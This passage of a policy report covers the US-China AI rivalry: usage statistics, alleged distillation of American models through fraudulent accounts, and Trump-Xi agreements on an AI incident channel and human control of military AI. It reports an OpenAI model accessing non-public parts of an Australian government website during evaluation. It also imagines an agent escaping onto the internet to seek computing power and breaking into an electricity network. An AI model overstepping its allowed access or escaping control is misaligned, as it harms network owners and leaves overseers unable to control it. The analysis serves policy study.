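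Foreign companies can generally trade on American exchanges, so a Chinese company that rented chips abroad might also be able to hedge its rent. But Chinese developers are short of chips, and hedging wouldn't get them any more.

Supporters also argue that trading will move offshore if the United States has no market of its own, a point the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made to the CFTC. That may well be right, and American exchanges and regulators would be worse off. But running the market in a commodity is different from controlling the commodity. The London Metal Exchange sets the world's reference price for copper, although Britain mines almost none. Hosting the exchange has not given Britain control of copper, nor did China gain control when a Hong Kong company bought the exchange in 2012.

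The strongest evidence against Selig's claim is that the United States built its lead in compute without a futures market of this kind. He may have meant winning the race later, when companies will be borrowing more, and a market that opened in 2027 would first affect data centres not yet financed. A badly built market could also do harm, if a manipulated index raised costs for the companies it was meant to protect. A person familiar with the CFTC's decision told the Financial Times that leadership in AI was one reason for the delay, according to 金融界. The market mattered enough to the government's plans that the regulator did not want Wall Street to rush it.

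## Records of use and of training on rivals' outputs

China does better on records of use than on tests of the best models or counts of chips. Developers download Chinese open-weight models more than American ones, although American companies run the most popular chatbots outside China. American companies also say, citing their own logs, that Chinese developers have collected millions of answers from American models to train on, which would make the test results harder to interpret.

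### Downloads and traffic

Hugging Face, an American website, hosts most of the world's open-weight models and counts their downloads. Researchers who analysed its records found that Chinese models accounted for 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025 and American models for 15.8%, with the rest going to models from other countries and independent developers. Alibaba's Qwen models alone had passed 700 million downloads by January 2026.

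Download counts measure copies of a file rather than users. An automated testing system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, while a company can serve a million customers from a single copy. The totals also favour small models that run on ordinary computers, so they are weak evidence of who makes the best large one. They understate the use of Chinese models, because Hugging Face has been unreachable from mainland China since 2023 and many developers there use Alibaba's site, ModelScope, instead.

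Traffic is a closer measure of real use. OpenRouter, an American service that lets programmers send requests to hundreds of models, publishes the number of tokens each model handles. OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz found in a joint study that Chinese open-weight models handled 13% of the service's traffic on average over the year to November 2025, and nearly 30% in some weeks. Chinese newspapers added up the tokens handled by the site's most popular models and calculated that Chinese models overtook American ones in the week of 9 February 2026, by 4.12 trillion tokens to 2.94 trillion.

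OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers who shop around on price, and a free trial of one model can distort its figures for weeks. Those figures also leave out the much larger volume that companies buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or a cloud provider. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in late 2025 that Chinese models accounted for only about 1% of businesses' language model use. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, but its estimate probably differs from OpenRouter's figures more because the two counted different customers. Large companies with legal departments are slower to try a Chinese model than a programmer working alone is.

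American companies have probably used Chinese models more since then. *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026) reports that companies were increasingly choosing these models because they cost less. Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to the commerce secretary in July with his concerns about this. Cotton (2026) accepted that the United States led in the most advanced closed models, but thought recent Chinese progress had exposed "alarming gaps". These accounts are better evidence that use is growing than of Chinese models' market share.

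### Chatbot users and adoption by country

The main American chatbot has more users than its Chinese counterpart. OpenAI said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. QuestMobile, which tracks Chinese apps, put ByteDance's Doubao, the most popular chatbot in China, at about 172 million monthly users that autumn. Both have grown since. The gap was wider than these numbers suggest, because ChatGPT's weekly count leaves out people who used it only once or twice a month.

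The two companies hardly compete for the same users, though. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and few Westerners have heard of Doubao. Chinese chatbots have done best abroad in countries where American ones are restricted or absent. Microsoft estimated in early 2026 that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia.

It is harder to say which population uses AI more. Microsoft estimated that 28% of working-age people in the United States and about 16% in China used AI in late 2025, which ranked the United States 24th in the world. The official China Internet Network Information Center counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 43% of China's whole population. An American survey from August 2025 found that 55% of adults under 65 used generative AI.

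Microsoft estimates AI use from activity on devices that run its software, then adjusts the figures for each country. This method probably misses much of the use in China, where people mostly use AI on phones and in Chinese apps. The two surveys asked people whether they used AI, and someone who had tried it once may have answered yes. By the survey figures, a larger share of Americans use AI, but China has about five times as many users. The US count is about 113 million, which is 55% of the roughly 205 million Americans aged 18 to 64.

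Estimates of how many American companies use AI vary just as much. The Census Bureau found that 17 to 18% of firms were using AI around the end of 2025. Ramp, which issues payment cards to businesses, found that nearly half of its customers were paying for it. The Census Bureau counts each firm equally, regardless of size, while Ramp's customers include many technology companies. Neither figure separates American models from Chinese ones, and Ramp's payment data doesn't capture the use of free Chinese models that companies run on their own machines.

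If Trump meant wider use, he was right about chatbots in most of the world and probably right about the share of people using AI, but wrong about downloads. Most of these counts are at least a year old, and this market changes fast.

### How China leads in open models while trailing in the best ones

The leading American companies keep their best models closed, so anyone who wants to download a model must choose between the best Chinese models and weaker American ones. A Chinese developer can therefore win this part of the market without making a better model than OpenAI or Anthropic. By Raschka's calculation, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months ahead of the best American one in December.

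Price is the most obvious attraction. Only Anthropic sets the price of a Claude model, even when a cloud company resells it. Any company with enough chips can host an open-weight model, so competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Many customers prefer the Chinese models even though the American ones are more powerful, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

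Suppose a company has 100 jobs, of which a cheap Chinese model can do 90 and only the best American model can do the other ten. If the Chinese model costs $0.10 a job and the American one $1, the company pays

90 × $0.10 + 10 × $1 = $19,

compared with $100 for using the American model throughout. The Chinese model handles 90% of the work, yet the American company collects $10 of the $19. A count of traffic would show China far ahead and a count of revenue would show the United States slightly ahead, for the same customer.

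The freedom to modify a model can matter more than its price. A company with the weights can retrain the model on its own documents, shrink it to run on a cheaper chip, and keep confidential data on its own machines. Nobody can withdraw the model or change it without warning. Anysphere, the San Francisco company that makes the coding tool Cursor, acknowledged basing its latest product on one of Moonshot's open models, according to PBS's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models*. Anysphere competes with Anthropic and OpenAI in coding tools, so it has good reason not to depend on their models.

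Giving models away also suits Chinese policy, because free models spread faster than expensive ones. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Beijing's policymakers want to use AI as a tool throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. But Moonshot gets no payment when someone downloads Kimi and runs it privately, while OpenAI and Anthropic can spend their customers' fees on chips. A lead in downloads therefore brings in less money for developing the next model than a lead in sales.

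### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Toner (2026), testifying to the Senate in April, cited a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who gave the technique its name. In its original form, the developer owns both models. For every word in a text, the teacher produces a probability for each possible next word, and training reduces the quantity

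loss = −Σ *p*(*w*) × log *q*(*w*),

where *p*(*w*) is the teacher's probability for the word *w*, *q*(*w*) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the words. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6% as the capital of Australia, the student learns the right answer and also which mistake is the most tempting.

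A rival that only buys access to a closed model usually sees the finished text and not the probabilities. It can still distil that model (the teacher) by training its own model (the student) to treat each word the teacher wrote as the correct one. The rival writes a large set of problems, collects the teacher's answers, discards those that fail a check (a program that doesn't run, for example), and trains the student on the rest. It can also ask the teacher to grade the student's answers and reward the student for high marks.

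Training on a stronger model's answers saves a lot of work on hard problems. If a model learning by trial and error solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it needs about 1,000 attempts to get one good example, while a stronger model may supply one at the first request. In 2025, DeepSeek compared the two methods on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition after training by trial and error, and 73% when trained instead on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by the larger R1 model.

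The student model doesn't receive the teacher's weights or design, and it learns mainly the skills its developer thought to ask the teacher about. The developer still needs chips to train a capable base model on trillions of words.

American companies routinely distil their own models to make small, cheap versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of its terms of service. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

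### The accusations

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It repeated the accusation on 12 February 2026 in a memo to the House committee on competition with China, describing "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI cited as evidence accounts it associated with DeepSeek employees and code they had written to collect answers automatically, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

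Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, it accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 more, according to Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

| Accused developer | Exchanges with Claude alleged | Skills allegedly sought |
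|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, use of software tools, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June 2026) | not specified in Freifeld's account |

Google and xAI have made similar accusations, according to Mahmood, who testified to the House committee in April for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank.

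Anthropic's evidence consists of IP addresses, data attached to the requests, and patterns in the requests themselves. It says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. Its case against MiniMax looks the strongest, because Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that time, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

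No outsider can check these logs. If Anthropic read them correctly, they show that Chinese developers collected the answers, but not how much the answers improved their models. Engineers also use rival models for everyday programming and for comparison with their own, and a count of exchanges would include those uses. The repeated requests for graded answers and worked reasoning are harder to explain as either of these.

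The volumes are large enough to matter. Alibaba's alleged total is 36 times the number of examples DeepSeek used in its Qwen experiment, though DeepSeek's own alleged total is less than a fifth of the number used in the experiment. At an assumed 2,000 tokens an answer and $25 per million tokens, Alibaba's alleged 28.8 million answers would come to about 58 billion tokens and cost only about $1.4 million. DeepSeek trained the base model behind R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, about 250 times as many, so distilled answers can be a tiny part of a model's training data and still give it much of its skill in an area such as coding.

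DeepSeek has denied copying OpenAI's reasoning on purpose. In its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, the company said that the web pages in its training data included some answers written by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, since the web contains a lot of such text, but it would not explain the accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic described.

### The July 2026 investigation

On 21 July, five days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the administration would look into whether Chinese developers had stolen from American models. "We have the ability to sanction them because of this theft," he said, according to MeriTalk. He said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones.

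Bessent did not explain what he meant by watermarks. The word normally means a pattern that a developer hides in its model's text. An American developer's pattern in a Chinese model's answers would be good evidence of training on American outputs. People also use the word loosely when a Chinese model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT. That is much weaker evidence, because a model can learn to do this from ordinary web pages.

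The next day, US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a US-China feud threatens safety efforts*. Schwartz reported that the Commerce Department's export control agency was also formally investigating whether Moonshot and others had obtained advanced American chips.

Answers from Fable 5 could have shaped only the last stages of Kimi K3's training. A model that large takes months to train, and Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Nobody could use Fable 5 for part of that time, because Anthropic disabled access worldwide after the Commerce Department restricted the model on 12 June, as Freifeld reported. But developers teach much of a model's coding and tool use in the last stages of training, and Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

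Moonshot denied the accusation. An executive, Huang Zhenxin, said Kimi K3's gains came mainly from an original design and not from distilling existing models, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI丨美將調查華涉蒸餾美模型 貝桑:或制裁中國*. In Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, attributed Bessent's remarks to American anxiety.

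The Chinese government first replied directly on 27 July, the day Trump answered a question about the investigation by saying the US was leading substantially. In the Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said that the accusations lacked any evidence or legal basis and ignored how soon Chinese models had followed American ones and that some Chinese models already led the world. The ministry also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It said nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

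The speed of Chinese releases is a weak defence, since fast copying would also produce short gaps. The charge of a double standard is stronger. Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, said in July that it had based the design of its Inkling model largely on DeepSeek-V3 and had used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the later stages of training, Asia Times reported. Moonshot, however, had published its model for others to use, while Anthropic had forbidden Chinese developers to use Claude. American companies have also had disputes over their use of other people's work. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

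According to Axios, the administration accepted small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, but considered it theft to collect a model's outputs on a large scale through fraudulent accounts or in breach of a company's terms.

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

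The figure of "billions of tokens" is consistent with Anthropic's counts, but it doesn't establish that distillation is central to the Chinese models. For that, the agencies would need to show how much worse the models would be without it. The agencies wrote the advisory to warn American companies and recommend defences, so its summary asserts the benefit of distillation without measuring it.

A week later Bessent told a House committee that distillation was a polite scientific word for stealing and that it gave Washington a way to act against Beijing, 凤凰网 reported. The Chinese embassy replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique.

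The Treasury does not appear to have sanctioned any developer for distillation by early December. In June, Washington put off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to avoid friction with Beijing, although an interagency panel had approved the step (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). It did blacklist Alibaba's Singapore unit in November, but for the unit's ties to the chip supplier Megaspeed (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*). Alibaba denies diverting any chips. Existing export controls also do not cover distillation (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*).

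### What distillation implies for the lead

If Chinese developers owe much of their progress to American models, their test scores overstate what they could do alone. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, can appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost, according to ASIS. The results of Chinese models fit his description. They did best on familiar tests and worst on long or unusual tasks, where a distilled model would be likely to struggle. Tuning for well-known benchmarks would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

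Anthropic goes further and argues that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on American models, so it does not prove that export controls have failed. The argument is coherent, though Anthropic has a commercial interest in it. Just Security similarly concluded that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Engineering could still have played a large part, and Thinking Machines Lab would not have borrowed DeepSeek's design if DeepSeek had only been copying.

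Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is the most direct sign so far that distillation was saving a Chinese developer time, though it rests on one anonymous source. New limits on renting chips abroad could push the release into 2027. Z.ai did release a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that month, and says a new design lets it match models three to four times its size.

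Safeguards against distillation and limits on chips arrived almost together, so if Chinese models fall well behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which was responsible. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as caught between the US government and their American rivals.

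A Chinese model that writes good code is just as useful to its owner, or to a hacker, wherever it learned to do so, so someone comparing today's models doesn't need to settle any of this. How it learned does matter for forecasting, because a developer that mostly imitates others will follow American models closely but is unlikely to pass them. Its short lag would not mean that China was about to take the lead.

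But the same facts suggest that American companies will find it hard to keep a lead in models once the models are on sale. Anthropic says Alibaba's alleged campaign lasted about six weeks. If a developer took that long to collect answers and another two months to train on them and test the result, it could release a model with some of the same skills about three and a half months after the American launch. Chinese models trail by two to seven months on the tests, so copying could be fast enough to explain the lag, though this does not prove that it does.

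American companies can respond by limiting sales of their models. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it also kept the model from anyone hoping to distil it. But a company that withholds its best model loses the sales that pay for the next one. Stricter checks also drive away honest customers. Toner described this to the Senate as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to access.

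In the spring, Uren (2026) doubted in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* that Washington's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Axios in July that distillation was "definitely a technical issue". The delay at Z.ai supports his view, since it resulted from the companies' own safeguards, not from any sanction.

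## What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

Trump and Xi discussed AI in September, as Trump had predicted at the White House in August. They agreed to a government-to-government AI dialogue and a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. These agreements do not limit what either country may build, and neither government has published the details needed to make the direct line usable.

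Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Beijing in May

American and Chinese officials had held formal talks on AI only once before, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to controls on chips, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two sides issued no joint statement. At a summit in Lima that November, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described this as the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached.

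The Geneva talks lapsed when Biden left office. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that someone who had urged Trump's incoming team to continue them found the team "far more laissez-faire" and not very interested. The administration changed its mind in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model it restricted because of its hacking ability. Alarmed officials in both capitals quietly discussed reviving talks about an emergency channel before Trump's trip. The idea of a direct line was therefore at least four months old when the leaders agreed to it.

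Trump told reporters on the flight out of Beijing on 15 May that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he said "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). He also told Fox News that the United States was leading China in AI "by a lot", that he had discussed this with Xi, and that Xi was "very surprised" by American progress. The Chinese announcement of the talks does not mention any such reaction.

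The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards on trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The formal announcement of an AI dialogue came from the Chinese foreign ministry on 19 May. Xinhua's report of it, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), gives no date, agenda or list of participants for the dialogue.

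Bessent described the planned talks on "AI protocols" more enthusiastically than the fact sheet did. He called them one of the summit's three most important achievements, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. He said the talks were meant to stop powerful models from reaching "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs.

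That goal is harder for China to accept than it sounds, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and gangs can download them too. If the talks led to limits on releasing such models, Chinese companies would lose far more than American ones. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai, had already warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open models, cloud services or scientific exchange, though she wanted the two countries to exchange incident reports and testing methods. She also said China would not accept rules that the United States had defined alone.

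### Talks inside the trade talks

Bessent said in May that the talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. They began about 18 weeks after the Beijing summit.

On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials were planning a meeting before Xi's visit, with Bessent leading the American side. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group expected little from a first meeting, though he thought the two sides might agree on some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Bessent also threatened sanctions that day against Chinese developers for distilling American models.

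The meeting took place on the weekend of 19–20 September, as part of the regular trade negotiations between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, which is standard diplomatic language. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent concentrated on setting up the incident channel.

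Assigning AI to the trade teams helps because Bessent and He already met regularly and had direct access to their leaders. But neither is an expert on AI, and mismatched delegations had been a problem in Geneva. The United States sent a largely technical team while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. If negotiators discuss AI warnings alongside tariffs, soybeans and chips, either side can also hold up the warnings to get something else.

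### The two September texts

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September, with the main talks on the 24th. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump wrote that morning that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". Xi was keener, at least in public, and said in his opening remarks that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

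The two governments published separate lists of results rather than a joint statement on AI. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* on the state visit late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and the Chinese list appeared the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight Chinese items. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both lists' AI passages in full.

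| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | the two countries "established" them | the two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
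| Direct line | a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The passages are so alike that officials must have negotiated a common draft. Most importantly, both governments promised to exchange views and set up a channel, but neither promised to report anything in particular through it or gave a date by which it would be working.

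A session in October would have fit the American wording ("by") but not the Chinese ("in"). Both texts refer to the *next* exchange, so both governments seem to have counted the September weekend as the first.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Trump had begun using the name that month because he disliked the word "artificial". Neither the Chinese list nor Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen summit two months later uses the name.

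If SI simply means AI, the two texts commit the governments to the same thing. But elsewhere "superintelligence" means AI far beyond human ability, and by that definition an accident with one of today's models would not be an "SI incident." According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the White House said the leaders had chosen the term for the emerging technologies covered by the arrangement. That leaves some room to argue about where ordinary AI ends and SI begins, which an official could use to avoid reporting an embarrassing failure.

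Two days after the Chinese list appeared, China's foreign ministry said the country was ready to continue the AI dialogue with Washington. Xinhua's Japanese service reported that the ministry also said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. The United States did not endorse that position in 2024, according to Geopolitechs. The two countries can hold talks without agreeing on the UN's role, but the question would arise as soon as they tried to include other countries.

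The Chinese list ends with a separate agreement by the two armed forces to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, noted that the Chinese statement gave few details. Neither government said whether they would handle a military AI accident through the AI channel or the military one.

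### What Bessent said the talks would cover

Bessent gave the fullest description of the plan on 10 November, in a New York speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Either government would also be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models.

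EconoTimes pointed out that China's public summary did not list these subjects. They are therefore best understood as the American agenda. In May, Bessent had spoken mainly of keeping powerful models from non-state actors, but in November he put testing and misunderstandings first. This brought him closer to what Chinese specialists had been asking for. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had proposed exchanges on safety testing, joint or parallel exercises and a way to communicate about incidents, because she thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic.

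Comparing test methods carries some risk, because a good test of hacking ability reveals some of the tester's worries, and a developer could train a model to pass it. The United States would also give more than it received if its testers were further ahead than China's, as its developers are. But both countries already publish a lot. The American and British evaluators described their tests of Kimi K3 openly, and a Chinese official could learn something from those reports without any dialogue. The riskiest material, such as the exact tasks and the ways a model got past its safeguards, could stay private at first.

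### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, three days after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's major achievements.

AsiaOne quotes Trump describing the agreement in three ways. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

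These are quite different commitments. Suppose a general approves an air campaign on Monday and a computer program picks 500 targets over the following week, with nobody checking them. A human was involved in launching the operation, so both countries could call this acceptable under the last version. Under the first, a human would have to take part in all 500 decisions. Even that may not require much. An officer who spent ten seconds on each target would get through the list in

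500 × 10 seconds = 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes.

He would be "involved" in every decision without having time to judge any of them. Bessent didn't say how much involvement is enough, which actions count as major, or whether an attack on another country's computers is a military action. Udinmwen (2026) reported more than a week later, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

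The official Chinese account supports only a general principle. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". He did not mention weapons or military decisions in that passage, and Xinhua presented the remark as his own view, not as an agreement between the leaders. He had said nearly the same in his opening remarks in Washington in September, so the phrase is not evidence of a new agreement in November.

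Bessent may still be right. He travelled with Trump, he had led the American side of the AI talks, and if he had invented an agreement, he would have risked a Chinese denial. The understanding would also follow naturally from the one on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi reached in Lima. Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, had argued in May that the two countries should build on that consensus with more detailed rules. But he thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so they would need to agree on specific red lines. Without a Chinese text, nobody outside the governments can tell whether Xi accepted Bessent's broad version, his narrow one or only the general principle.

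Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, because satellite photographs of a missile silo don't show whether an officer or a program chose a target. Such an agreement therefore works mainly by giving each country's commanders a rule to follow. That has some value, since neither government wants its software to start a war by mistake.

### Whether the November exchange took place

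It is unclear whether officials held the November session of the dialogue. The governments had still not announced a date by 17 November, EconoTimes reported. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and he may have counted the leaders' conversation there as the November session. But neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the Reuters report of Bessent's interview the next day, carried by AsiaOne, mentions a session of the dialogue.

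A session could have taken place with little publicity, as the one in September did, though neither government had an obvious reason to hide it, because both had promised it. If it did not, the delay would fit the pattern since May, when Bessent's timetable slipped by at least two months. It is also unclear who attended or would have attended.

As of mid-November, the incident channel had no publicly known staff, threshold or procedure. In September, Berkowitz noted that neither side had explained which incidents would qualify or what a notification would contain. The governments may have settled some of this in private. They could keep a telephone number secret without making it less useful, but secret thresholds are less satisfactory because the companies whose models cause the incidents need to know what to report.

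### An imaginary incident

To see the gaps, suppose a Chinese company is testing an unreleased AI agent in Hangzhou on a Saturday. The agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into an American electricity company's network, looking for more computing power. It damages nothing. The Chinese company's engineers notice after six hours and shut it down, but by then the Americans have found the intrusion and traced it to China.

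The first gap is between the company and its own government. The September texts commit the two governments but don't require developers to tell anyone about a fault, and engineers may prefer to fix it quietly. In June 2026 an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian government website for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation. Australia is an American ally, yet its government heard of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A channel between governments would not have shortened that delay, because the delay came before any government knew.

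If the company reports the incident, officials in Beijing must decide whether it is serious. Nobody lost power or data, but the agent reached a network that controls electricity, and another copy might do worse. The incident would count under a threshold based on what the agent was able to reach, but not under one based on damage. The governments have not said which they prefer.

Next, somebody has to make the call. In China, He Lifeng's trade team, the foreign ministry, and the internet and industry regulators could each claim the job. In Washington, the Treasury negotiated the channel, but the Commerce Department has the model testers and the intelligence agencies have the evidence about the break-in. It is Saturday morning in Washington and Saturday night in Beijing, so without a named office on duty at weekends, the warning could easily wait until Monday.

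A useful warning would describe how the agent escaped, which weakness it exploited and whether other copies are running. Those details would also tell the Americans a good deal about an unreleased Chinese model and how well its developers control it. Washington is already threatening Chinese developers with sanctions, so a Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether the Americans would use the warning as evidence.

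Finally, the Americans have to decide whether to believe it. Christopher LaRoche argued in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article about the channel that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Xiao Qian had given the same warning in May.

Some invented numbers show how much this depends on shared expectations. Suppose American officials believe that, of every 100 intrusions like this one, 20 are accidents and 80 are deliberate. They expect China to report 80% of the accidents and to disguise 20% of the attacks as accidents. They would then receive

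20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.2 = 32 warnings,

of which 16 would be true. A warning would raise the chance of an accident from 20% to 50%, which helps but doesn't settle the matter. If China disguised only 5% of its attacks, there would be 20 warnings, and 16 of them, or 80%, would be true. A channel is therefore worth much more if lying through it is costly, for instance because experts follow up each warning with technical questions.

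The Americans could also learn something from the absence of a warning. In the first case, 68 intrusions would come without one, and only four of those would be accidents, so the Americans would have good reason to treat all 68 as attacks. But if Chinese officials have a stricter idea of what is "serious" and report only half of the accidents, ten of the intrusions without a warning would be accidents. The Americans would then mistake more than twice as many accidents for attacks as they expected to, although neither side had lied about an accident or broken a promise. This is the best argument for agreeing on a threshold for "serious" before the first call.

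Bessent spoke of incidents involving a country's own models. It's not obvious that China would have anything to report if a gang in a third country downloaded a Chinese open-weight model, stripped out its safeguards and attacked an American hospital. The Chinese government would probably learn of the attack after Washington did. In another case, the Washington Examiner reported that the administration pressed Anthropic to disable two Claude models after a hacking incident linked to China. Because the models were American, Washington might have been expected under Bessent's definition to warn Beijing about hackers it suspected of working for Beijing.

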